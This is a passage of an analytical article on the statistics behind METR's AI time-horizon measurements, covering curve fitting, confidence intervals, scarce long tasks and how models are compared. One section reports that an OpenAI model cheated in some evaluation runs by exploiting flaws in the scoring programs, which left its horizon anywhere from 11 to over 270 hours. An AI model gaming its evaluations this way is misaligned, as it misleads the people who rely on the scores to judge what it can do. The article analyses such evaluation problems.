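His item-response model gives every task its own slope as well as its own difficulty. He estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. He then calculated 80% horizons for tasks of average difficulty, which he calls "typical", and for randomly drawn tasks, which he calls "marginal":

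| 80% horizon | METR | Moss, typical | Moss, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 15 min | 21 min | 0.8 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 min | about 110 min | about 5 min |

(The second row comes from Kwa, who read Moss's figures off a chart and thought that they were for Opus 4.5.)

Kwa and Barry replied that METR's horizons are closer to Moss's marginal version. METR fits its curve to runs on all the tasks, including the unusually easy and hard ones, so the spread in difficulty makes the fitted curve flatter even though the formula has no term for it. Moss accepted that he had been wrong to call METR's horizons typical, but he doubted that they were marginal either, since METR never explicitly averages over the possible difficulties.

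The example supports Kwa and Barry. METR would see only the success rates for randomly drawn tasks, which fall from 96% at 15 minutes to 19% at 16 hours. A curve fitted to these rates has a slope of about 0.7 and an 80% horizon of about one hour. That is close to the correct figure for a random task, so METR doesn't need to know how much the tasks differ.

METR's real slopes are also in this region. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a forum post that reran METR's code on the data from the 2025 paper, found slopes between 0.49 and 0.78 per doubling for AIs. The flattening would produce slopes like these, but they don't prove that the slopes for single tasks are steeper.

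It is harder to explain why Moss's marginal horizons are so short. With a slope of 1.5 and his spread of 4.7, the 80% horizon for a random task would be 2.3 times shorter than for an average one. Steeper slopes increase this ratio, but only up to about

4.7^0.84 ≈ 3.7

because 80% of tasks are less than 0.84 standard deviations harder than average. Moss's typical and marginal horizons differ by a factor of more than 20. Some of the difference may come from letting the slope vary between tasks. If a task's slope is very shallow, an AI's success rate stays near 50% even when the task is short, and a few such tasks can lower the average a lot.

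Barry suspected another cause. Moss's estimate of the spread includes tasks whose lengths experts guessed, so errors in those guesses look like differences in difficulty. Barry had built a similar statistical model that handled these tasks separately and defined the horizon only for tasks with measured times. For recent leading AI models, it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

Errors in human times could make METR's 80% horizons too short. In the example, if these errors caused half of the variance in difficulty, the true spread would be 1.4 doublings instead of two, and the 80% horizon for a random task of known length would be about 1 hour 23 minutes instead of 1 hour 1 minute.

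Researchers still disagree about how much of the spread is real and how much the slopes vary between tasks. Moss expects his typical and marginal horizons to move closer together once someone models the errors in human times.

The dispute matters less for forecasts. If growth is exponential, Moss expects the typical 80% horizon to reach one month of human work in February 2029 and the marginal 80% horizon to reach it 20 months later, in October 2030. Under his two accelerating trends, the delays are 11 and 14 months.

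### Why failures on easy tasks raise the 50% horizon

METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AIs sometimes fail them. Maximum likelihood penalises these failures heavily. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of tasks and the AI passes 90% of its runs, the average penalty is 0.69 per run. The penalty would be 0.47 for a prediction of 99% and 0.33 for a prediction of 90%. A flatter slope can reduce the penalty by lowering the predictions for short tasks, but it also raises them for long ones.

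For a strong AI, this lengthens the 50% horizon. Most of the suite's tasks are shorter than the AI's horizon, and there are no tasks longer than 30 hours to lower the curve at long task lengths.

Barry tested this in his March 2026 note for METR by changing every failure in Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks of less than 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Given these figures, the original and altered curves cross at around five hours, where both predict a success rate slightly above 60%. The original curve is lower on shorter tasks and higher on longer ones.

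Only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped substantially. Barry attributes this to the model being closest to the end of the suite, where the data constrain the curve least.

Until 3 March 2026, the mistaken penalty on steep slopes in METR's code made the curves flatter still. Instead of the log-likelihood alone, the code maximised

C × Σ w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)) − β²

with C set to 10. This is called regularization, and statisticians often use it to prevent extreme estimates. Here it pulled β towards zero, and Barry saw no good reason for that. METR has since set C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

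The mistake made the 50% horizons of strong AIs too long and those of weak AIs too short, so growth in the 50% horizon looked slightly too fast. Most tasks in the suite are longer than a weak AI's horizon, so when its curve flattens, it crosses 50% at a shorter length. The correction for recent models is at most 20%, only about a third of a doubling. The 80% horizons were generally too short for all AIs.

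### Other curves for the same results

Finding one mistake made Barry want to check how much other modelling choices matter. In the same note for METR, he fitted several alternatives to each AI's results:

- A fixed slope came from pulling each AI's β towards the average. Predictions of new results kept improving as Barry pulled harder, so he went all the way to a single β.
- A reliability ceiling multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, which allows for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one in 100, inspired the number. In another version, Barry also allowed for correlation between runs of the same task.
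- A Cauchy curve approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly. Suppose that it and METR's curve both give 50% at four hours and 75% at two hours. On a task of just under four minutes, METR's curve predicts 99.9%, while the Cauchy curve predicts 95%.
- A Weibull curve treats failure like a death in a medical study, with a risk that can rise or fall.
- Least squares keeps METR's curve, or the Cauchy curve, but minimises squared errors, so a confident wrong prediction costs much less than under maximum likelihood.
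- LOESS fits a separate straight line around each task length, using the nearest half of the data.
- A monotone spline can bend differently for each AI.

He also tried fitted values that fall as task length increases, and a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length. Unlike the other methods, LOESS and the rolling average can make an AI look better on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

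For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most alternatives gave a shorter 50% horizon than METR's curve, and often a longer 80% horizon. Several of the estimates follow from the percentages that Barry gives for his correction for errors in human times:

| Curve for Opus 4.6, before that correction | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
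|---|---|---|
| METR's curve | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Reliability ceiling | about 11 h 15 min | about 1 h 17 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | about 1 h 08 min |
| Fixed slope | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 36 min |

The fixed slope makes the biggest difference here because it doesn't let a few surprising results flatten the curve of a single AI.

Barry tested how well each curve predicts by removing one task family at a time from an AI's results, refitting the curve and predicting the missing results. He compared the curves by squared error and log score. The fixed-slope curve did best on both. LOESS, Weibull and most versions of METR's curve did similarly well, so the test gives little reason to choose between them.

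Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed that a fixed slope does better on 11 of their 12 measures. The exception was a score for the 50% horizon that weighted all tasks equally. So the evidence that a fixed slope predicts success better overall is stronger than the evidence that it gives a better estimate of the 50% horizon.

If all AIs are given the same slope, the 80% horizon adds no information about how they compare. If Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon, the same ratio holds for every other AI, and both horizons double at the same rate. METR fits a separate slope for each AI, which lets the ratio vary, but the slope estimates are noisy. In his January note for METR, Kwa recommends a more flexible curve for users who need reliable results, but only if the task suite is large enough to support it.

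### Constant and falling failure rates

Some of these curves correspond to theories of why AIs fail on longer tasks. The simplest is the constant failure rate that Ord proposed. Success then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying material, and the 50% horizon h is the AI's half-life:

p = 2^(−t / h)

Once h is known, the formula gives every other horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a ratio of 0.25 between the 80% and 50% horizons, which Ord considered within the margin of error. For Opus 4.6, the ratio on METR's curve is only about 0.1, which fits the theory much less well.

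Gus Hamilton then fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data, which adds one number, k:

p = 2^(−(t / h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as a task goes on if k is less than 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted that his assumption of a constant rate was probably wrong. He estimated k at about 0.6 for AIs, with little change as they improved, and about 0.37 for humans.

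With k = 0.6, an AI with a four-hour horizon solves 88% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. A human with the same horizon and k = 0.37 does worse on the 15-minute tasks, solving 78%, but better on the 16-hour tasks, solving 31%.

The average failure rate can fall over time either because an AI becomes less likely to fail once it has got through the early part of a task, or because the tasks are a mixture with different constant failure rates. Suppose that half of the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. At the start, the average failure rate is about 37% per hour. After four hours, the AI has not yet failed in 84% of runs on the easier tasks, but only 6% of runs on the harder ones. Nearly all the remaining runs are on easier tasks, so the average failure rate has fallen to about 9% per hour, even though the rate for each kind of task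 has stayed the same.

Ord pointed out this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. A rough calculation suggests that it could explain most of Hamilton's result. In a Weibull curve, the logarithm of the time to failure has a standard deviation of 1.28 / k. If every task has a constant failure rate but the rates vary with Moss's spread of 4.7, whose logarithm is 1.55, then

k ≈ 1.28 / √(1.28² + 1.55²) ≈ 0.64

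This is close to the 0.6 that Ord reports. Errors in human times probably cause part of Moss's spread, and they would also lower k, so the low k is only weak evidence that AIs recover from mistakes. Both curves use only the final pass or fail, so finding the point in each run where the AI went wrong would give better evidence.

METR's curve can also follow from a theory of failure. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes that a long task is hard mainly because it is more likely to contain a very hard step. In its simple version, the AI and the task each draw a set of random numbers, and the AI succeeds if it has the highest one. If the AI draws h numbers and the task draws t, the chance of success is

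p = h / (h + t)

This is METR's curve with β = 1. The post's slopes for AIs correspond to β from 0.71 to 1.13, mostly a little below 1. According to the post, errors in task lengths may flatten the slope, and an AI can also fail on an easier step. A better theory would account for both the number of steps and their difficulty, but METR's data are probably too noisy to fit one.

### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon yet

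Curves that agree near the 50% horizon can differ greatly at high success rates. These are the results for an AI with a 50% horizon of four hours:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 1 h 17 min | 36 min | 3.5 min | 6% |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 1 h | 27 min | 2.4 min | 20% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 36 min | 10 min | 12 s | 20% |

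The Weibull curve and METR's curve agree at 4 and 16 hours, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 12. Ord reports a factor of 20 in the fits to real data. METR's curve fits slightly better overall, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, although much useful work requires 99% reliability.

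The uncertainty also affects forecasts. If horizons double every seven months, a constant failure rate implies that the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With k = 0.6, the delay is about six years.

Direct measurement would avoid the need to choose a curve, but it would take about 300 diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, according to Kwa's note for METR. A simple calculation gives a similar number. An AI that solves 99% of tasks has a 5% chance of solving 300 in a row, so a perfect score on 300 independent tasks is just enough to show with 95% confidence that an AI's success rate is above 99%. Covering METR's range from one second to 30 hours, in bands where the longest task is four times as long as the shortest, would take about 2,500 tasks, 11 times as many as TH1.1 has.

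The tasks must be diverse because near-copies could all miss the kind of problem that makes the AI fail in actual use. The share of faulty tasks must also be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks are broken or wrongly scored, even a perfect AI scores only 98%, and every AI's 99% horizon appears to be zero.

METR would need very short tasks to measure 99% horizons, and these are harder to design and time reliably, according to its results page. It expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two have grown at similar rates. This is plausible if slopes stay roughly constant, but the similarity is weak evidence because METR calculates both horizons from the same fitted curve, which has only two parameters. Even a stable trend wouldn't show whether an AI with a four-hour horizon is 99% reliable on two-minute tasks or only on tasks of a few seconds.

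## Estimates where long tasks are few

Estimating a 99% horizon requires many short tasks, while estimating a strong model's 50% horizon requires long tasks, including some that the model fails. METR has few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, 31 take a human eight hours or more, five take 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than about 30 hours.

When METR replaced TH1, it increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But the number of these with measured human times fell from six to five, or from 43% to 16%. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks that determined the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Those tasks were long enough in early 2025, when the leading model had a horizon of about an hour.

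### Why an upper limit needs failures

Suppose that a suite has 20 tasks of 16 hours each and that an AI's curve has a slope β of 1. By the odds formula, the AI's 50% horizon is then 16 hours multiplied by its odds of success:

| Tasks passed | Odds of success | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 1 | 16 hours |
| 15 of 20 | 3 | 48 hours |
| 18 of 20 | 9 | 144 hours |
| 19 of 20 | 19 | 304 hours |
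| 20 of 20 | infinite | no finite estimate |

The 11th pass adds less than four hours to the horizon, and the 19th adds 160. If the AI passes all 20 tasks, a longer horizon always fits the results better than a shorter one, so maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate.

METR's code still returns a number for an AI that passes every long task, because the AI will have failed some shorter ones. The formula then extends the curve from those shorter tasks to the length where it would cross 50%. Suppose that an AI solves 80% of eight-hour tasks and that the suite has nothing longer. These four curves all agree with that result:

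| Curve | Success at 2 hours | Success at 8 hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 95% | 80% | 25 hours |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 94% | 80% | 32 hours |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 91% | 80% | 53 hours |
| METR's curve, β = 0.6 | 90% | 80% | 81 hours |

The horizons differ by a factor of more than three, but the success rates on two-hour tasks differ by only five percentage points. Measuring a rate of about 92% to within 2.5 points would take more than 400 independent tasks, so only results on tasks of 25 to 80 hours could show which curve is right.

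A time horizon has no maximum, unlike a score on most benchmarks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) compares METR's tasks with MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so models can't score much higher by answering correctly, and their scores bunch together near the top. When a model fails almost none of METR's tasks, its estimated time horizon can become very long and its confidence interval stretches upwards.

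Faulty tasks can also put a false upper limit on the estimate. If an AI could solve any 16-hour task but one of five such tasks had a broken scoring program, the AI would pass only four. With a slope of 1, those results alone would give it a horizon of 64 hours.

### The intervals from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview

METR's intervals for three Anthropic models show what happened as horizons approached the end of the suite:

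| Model | Date and suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit / estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025, TH1 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026, TH1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026, TH1.1 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026, TH1.1 | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | at most 3.4 |

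(METR's January comparison of the two suites gives slightly different limits for Opus 4.5 on TH1, 110 and 1,268 minutes.)

The additional long tasks in TH1.1 greatly narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5. A few weeks later Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the interval was wide again. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed this model's horizon from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. (His starting figure is probably from before METR corrected the mistaken penalty on steep slopes in March.)

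This sensitivity comes from having so few very long tasks. If a model passes three of the five tasks of 16 hours or more, an exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such tasks runs from 15% to 95%. If all five took 16 hours and the slope were 1, that interval would put the horizon between 2 hours 45 minutes and 288 hours.

Results on shorter tasks rule out the lower end of this range, since a model with a three-hour horizon would fail most eight-hour tasks, but they constrain the upper end much less. A model with a 50-hour horizon would solve 86% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 288-hour horizon would solve 97%. TH1.1 has 26 tasks between 8 and 16 hours. If they all took eight hours, the model with the 50-hour horizon would fail about four of them and the other about one. Three unusually hard or easy tasks could therefore account for the difference between an estimate of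 50 hours and one of 288.

The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, although METR measured both models with the same suite. One likely reason is that the curve for Mythos Preview is steeper, so the same error in the success rate produces a smaller error in the horizon. Naam cites an 80% horizon of four hours for Mythos Preview, a quarter of 16 hours, which corresponds to a β of 1. Opus 4.6 had a β of about 0.6. The narrower interval therefore doesn't mean that METR had more evidence about tasks longer than 16 hours.

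When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1. The notice is more informative than the interval, whose upper limit of 55 hours is well beyond the longest task. A horizon of "at least 16 hours" means that the model is beyond the range METR can measure reliably, by an unknown amount.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus says he thinks people overreacted to this. He is answering the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who worried that Mythos Preview had "broken" the graph. Marcus points out that the suite lacks long enough tasks only for estimates at a 50% success rate, a level he considers arbitrary, and still has plenty for estimates at 80% or 95%.

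Mythos Preview's time horizon at 80% success is four hours, and there are many tasks both shorter and longer than that. But METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so surprising results on the longest tasks can still move it. This advantage is also temporary, because if the 80% horizon doubles every four months, it will go from four hours to 16 in eight months. Requiring 95% success would leave more time, but METR would then need many more tasks to measure the success rate precisely.

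### One model with three horizons

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated in some of the runs behind METR's June 2026 results, a problem that longer tasks alone would not solve. The 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs with cheating. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

Cheating here means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. Even if the reviewers agree on which runs involved cheating, they still have to decide how to score them.

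A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that an AI attempts 20 tasks of 16 hours. It solves eight honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on ten. With a slope of 1, the possible horizons are:

| Treatment of cheating | Passes | Tasks counted | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 8 | 20 | 10 h 40 min |
| Leave it out | 8 | 10 | 64 hours |
| Count it as success | 18 | 20 | 144 hours |

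The scoring rule can outweigh sampling error because it changes all ten results in the same direction. When the bootstrap redraws tasks, extra hard ones often balance extra easy ones, but the scoring rule stays the same in every redrawn suite. Each of the three horizons would have a confidence interval, but none would include the uncertainty about which rule to use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest horizon is at least 24 times the lowest, while the upper limit of Opus 4.6's confidence interval is 13 times the lower limit.

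None of the rules is clearly correct. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for someone who wants to know what work the AI will deliver, since a faked solution is useless. But it may underestimate ability, because the AI might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Leaving out the runs where the AI cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. If it cheats mainly when honest methods aren't working, this overestimates its ability. Counting cheating as success measures how well the AI gets a passing score, which can matter for security but isn't what the horizon is meant to describe.

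A better solution is to repair the task so the shortcut no longer works, then run it again. METR removed or revised some TH1 tasks for this reason. Repairs take time, though, and a stronger model may find new shortcuts in tasks that earlier models attempted without any.

### The cost of timing people for weeks

METR could restore the missing failures by adding tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours, as Lee suggests. Timing people on them would be expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. If half the attempts fail, two successful ones would cost about $32,000.

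The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and cost more than a million dollars. At METR's minimum rate, the wages would be only $160,000. The higher figure implies more than $300 per hour, which may be realistic for scarce specialists, but the total depends heavily on who does the work.

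Long tasks are hard to recruit for as well as expensive. Lee expects that many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to spend several weeks on one task. The people willing to do so may be slower or faster than the people timed on shorter tasks, which could distort the estimated doubling time.

One way around the shortage of long tasks is to predict long horizons from other benchmarks. Naam describes a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubles with each gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

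Such estimates extend a relationship into a range where nobody has checked it. If a new model scores ten points higher on the index than the last one METR measured, the rule of five points per doubling predicts a horizon four times as long. At four points per doubling, the horizon would be 5.7 times as long, and at six points, 3.2 times. The differences between these predictions grow as the new model's score rises.

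Data from actual work can give a more direct upper limit on AIs' time horizons, because AIs still fail many real tasks that take people a few hours. In October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, which puts their 50% horizon below four hours without extrapolating to tasks of several days. But the human times in these data are also estimates.

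### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published its most extensive attempt to deal with the limits of TH1.1. Kinniment and colleagues combine time horizons on an enlarged suite, TH2, with a capability index called MCI and tests of work that depends on judgement.

Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the human times for the much longer new tasks are estimates. Capabilities on tasks with checkable answers are still growing exponentially.

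*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the most specific figures, which come from The Information, a technology news site. It reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles about every 3.6 months. It gives no confidence interval for either figure.

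A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between the 131 days METR had measured on TH1.1 for models released since 2023 and the 89 days for those released since 2024. It isn't evidence that growth has slowed, or that it has sped up beyond what METR had already measured.

If the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, models reached a horizon of one working week in 2026, which is also earlier than some people expected. In April, Lee calculated that models would complete 40-hour tasks some time in 2027 if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months.

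It is much harder to say how fast horizons grew during 2026. Opus 4.6 came out in February and GPT-6 Astra about seven months later. The apparent doubling time between them depends on small corrections to either end:

| Opus 4.6 | GPT-6 Astra | Doublings in seven months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 40 hours | 1.7 | 4.0 months |
| 7 h 38 min | 40 hours | 2.4 | 2.9 months |
| 12 hours | 20 hours | 0.7 | 9.5 months |

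The second row uses Barry's corrected horizon for Opus 4.6, which allows for errors in the human times. The third row shows the result if the tasks that experts rate at a week really take half as long. An error of a factor of two is well within the range METR has found for expert estimates of single tasks, but many tasks would need to have the same error to shift the horizon this much.

### Tests of judgement

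METR also examined work that is hard to score automatically but important for AI research. In one test, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

These results have the opposite problem to those on TH1.1's long tasks. When no model succeeds, the test gives an upper limit on ability but can't show whether one model is closer to succeeding than another. For instance, if the researchers had judged 30 independent designs and rejected them all, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts could easily look the same as one that never succeeds.

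The philosophical test also shows why adding longer tasks isn't enough. A person can probably score an argument in much less than a working week, yet models that complete week-long programming tasks fall short at it. If METR put such judgements on the same curve as its programming tasks, the models' poor scoring would appear as failures on short tasks and flatten the curve. That could even lengthen a strong model's 50% horizon, as Barry found for failures on easy tasks. Reporting the two kinds of work separately is more informative.

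One explanation for the gap is how the models are trained. AI companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a good score. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the more creative evaluations but said that researchers have much more work to do.

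METR's scoring of open-ended work can also change the results. In earlier work, METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged the overall quality of their solutions than when automatic tests scored them. A model's horizon could therefore be shorter on TH2 than on TH1.1 because METR scored some of the tasks more strictly, even if the model's ability and the task lengths were the same.

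### What longer tasks improve and what they make harder

The new tasks should give METR more failures from strong models, which would improve the upper limit. Suppose that TH2 has 30 independent tasks of about 40 hours and that a model passes half of them. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is then 31% to 69%. With a slope of 1, the model's horizon is between about 18 and 88 hours. That range is still wide, but both ends are now based on results from actual 40-hour tasks.

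Those limits depend on the task lengths being right. This is harder to ensure in TH2 than in TH1.1 because METR can rarely pay several people to spend a week on the same task. If experts tend to overestimate how long week-long tasks take, every strong model's estimated horizon will be too long, and adding more such tasks won't correct the error.

Joining two suites into one trend is also difficult. In January, METR combined new TH1.1 results with old TH1 results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it had not retested. The long-run doubling time remained 196 days, although several models' horizons had changed a lot. Linking TH1.1 to TH2 is harder in one respect, because the early models would fail nearly all the long tasks and the newest models pass nearly all the short ones. Testing whether an hour on the new tasks is as hard as an hour on the old ones requires models that pass some tasks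 and fail others in both suites.

A capability index such as MCI can reduce this dependence on human time and show a change in the rate of progress without converting it into hours. According to Naam, METR estimated in a separate investigation of Anthropic that the company's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

But if a model passes every task, its estimated ability on an index has no upper limit, just as its horizon has none. The figure of 1.9 also depends on the index's points being equal steps of progress. With an index, METR doesn't have to time people for weeks, but it still has to find tasks that the best models can't do and score them correctly.

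## How results are reported and models compared

METR publishes a time horizon and a confidence interval for each AI, but most readers want to know which of two AIs is better and by how much. They can't tell this by checking whether the intervals overlap, because both AIs are tested on the same tasks. A suite with unusually hard tasks lowers both horizons and may leave the gap between them almost unchanged.

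### Two models on the same tasks

Suppose that two AIs each attempt the same 20 tasks once. A passes 12 and B passes 8. The variance of a pass-or-fail score is p × (1 − p), or 0.24 for both, so each success rate has a standard error of √(0.24 / 20), about 11 percentage points. The 95% intervals run from 39% to 81% for A and from 19% to 61% for B, so they overlap a lot. The variance of the difference between the two rates is

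(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)) / n

where n is the number of tasks. The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the share of tasks that both AIs passed minus the product of their success rates. If A passed all eight of B's tasks and four more, the covariance is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the AIs' results were unrelated, it would be zero:

| | Covariance | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for A's lead |
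|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated results | 0 | 15.5 points | −10 to 50 points |
| A passed everything B passed | 0.16 | 8.9 points | 2 to 38 points |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions. He calls the gain in precision "free", since the evaluator already has both models' scores and only has to subtract them question by question.

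Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a poor test of whether two models differ, even when their results are not paired. Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the estimates are two half-widths apart, but the difference between independent estimates becomes significant at √2 (about 1.4) half-widths.

The paired interval in the table is still too narrow. It treats the average difference as normally distributed, although the AIs differed on only four tasks. If the AIs were equally good, one of them would do better on all four tasks in 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, of cases. Bringing this chance below 5% would take at least six such tasks. Miller's formulas assume a large number of questions, but METR's suite has few long tasks. Like the bootstrap, the formulas show no uncertainty when an AI passes every task.

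### A paired bootstrap for horizons

A time horizon comes from a fitted curve, so the formula for averages doesn't apply directly. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages but accepts it for more complicated estimates. To compare two AIs, an analyst can adapt METR's hierarchical bootstrap:

1. Redraw the families and the tasks within them once, and use the same list of tasks for both AIs.
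2. Redraw each AI's runs separately, because chance in one AI's runs has nothing to do with chance in the other's.
3. Fit both success curves and record the ratio of the two horizons.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the ratio.

If the whole interval for the ratio of the first AI's horizon to the second's is above 1, the first AI has the longer horizon at the usual level of confidence. Suppose one redrawn suite has many hard tasks and gives horizons of 2 hours and 1.5 hours, while another has many easy tasks and gives 8 hours and 6 hours. Each AI's horizon is four times as long on the easier suite, but the first AI's horizon is a third longer than the second's on both suites.

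The published intervals allow a rougher check. Horizons vary by multiples, so the formula applies to their logarithms:

Var(log h₁ − log h₂) = Var(log h₁) + Var(log h₂) − 2 × Cov(log h₁, log h₂)

The intervals give the first two terms but not the covariance. It is possible, however, to calculate how strongly the errors in two horizons would have to correlate for the difference to be significant. With METR's TH1.1 estimates from January 2026, and log horizons assumed to be roughly normal, the results are:

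| Models compared | Ratio of horizons | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 and o3 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 1.5 | 0.84 |
| o3 and Claude Opus 4 | 1.2 | 0.94 |

The intervals of all four pairs overlap. The closest guide to the real correlation comes from METR's 2025 paper, which found an average correlation of 0.38 between models in how much better or worse than expected they did on the same tasks. At 0.38, only the first difference would be significant. But that average covers many pairs of models and includes chance differences between runs, so it may be too low for two recent models of similar ability. Kwa writes in METR's January note that error bars for comparisons are "a bit smaller" than those for single horizons. If the two models' intervals are equally wide, this is true only when the correlation is above 0.5.

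Pairing also removes some errors that the bootstrap doesn't account for. If every human time is too long by the same factor, the ratio of two horizons stays the same. So the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for a systematic error in human times affects the claim that an AI has a two-hour horizon, but not the claim that its horizon is twice as long as another AI's.

It can't remove errors that affect only one of the models, such as memorised solutions or undetected cheating. It also doesn't help if the horizons come from different suites, which is why METR couldn't directly compare growth rates on TH1 and TH1.1 over the whole period.

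### The dispute over METR's chart

In April 2026, critics argued that METR's intervals were too wide to separate models that plainly differ. They pointed out that the intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlapped substantially, although they considered the newer model obviously more capable.

A METR researcher agreed that the intervals are large but replied that they mostly reflect uncertainty about the task suite, so the differences between models are generally significant. The reply is right about the method, because overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equal. But "generally" may be too strong for models released a few months apart. By the calculation above, the errors in the horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 would have to correlate at 0.84 or more for the difference to be significant. METR could settle such cases by publishing an interval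 for the ratio of the two models' horizons.

The critics had a better case about how the chart looks. It cut off the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, whose upper limit was much further from the estimate than its lower limit. Lee notes that readers can see the full interval, from 5 to 66 hours, by hovering over the model's point. He also quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Someone who sees only a copy of the chart gets neither the warning nor the full interval. The METR researcher accepted that the real solution was probably to present the uncertainty better. Misreading has remained a problem. Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review, writing about the November update, said people often misinterpreted the original plot because its measures were complex.

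The critics also thought that the total of 228 tasks gave a false impression of precision. Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks of up to four minutes and 94% of those between 16 minutes and about an hour, so these tasks do little to help estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The critics asked why METR, which had enough money, hadn't added more long tasks.

The METR researcher called the shortage a real problem and said TH1.1 could not accurately measure Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. There were obstacles besides money. METR had built MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks, with Epoch AI, but it turned out to be less representative than the existing tasks, and models seemed to have partly mastered it before it was finished.

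METR tested models in Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and found no significant difference from its own scaffolds. The critics' third complaint, that METR had never run such tests and that its horizons were therefore too short, was mistaken, and they corrected their post.

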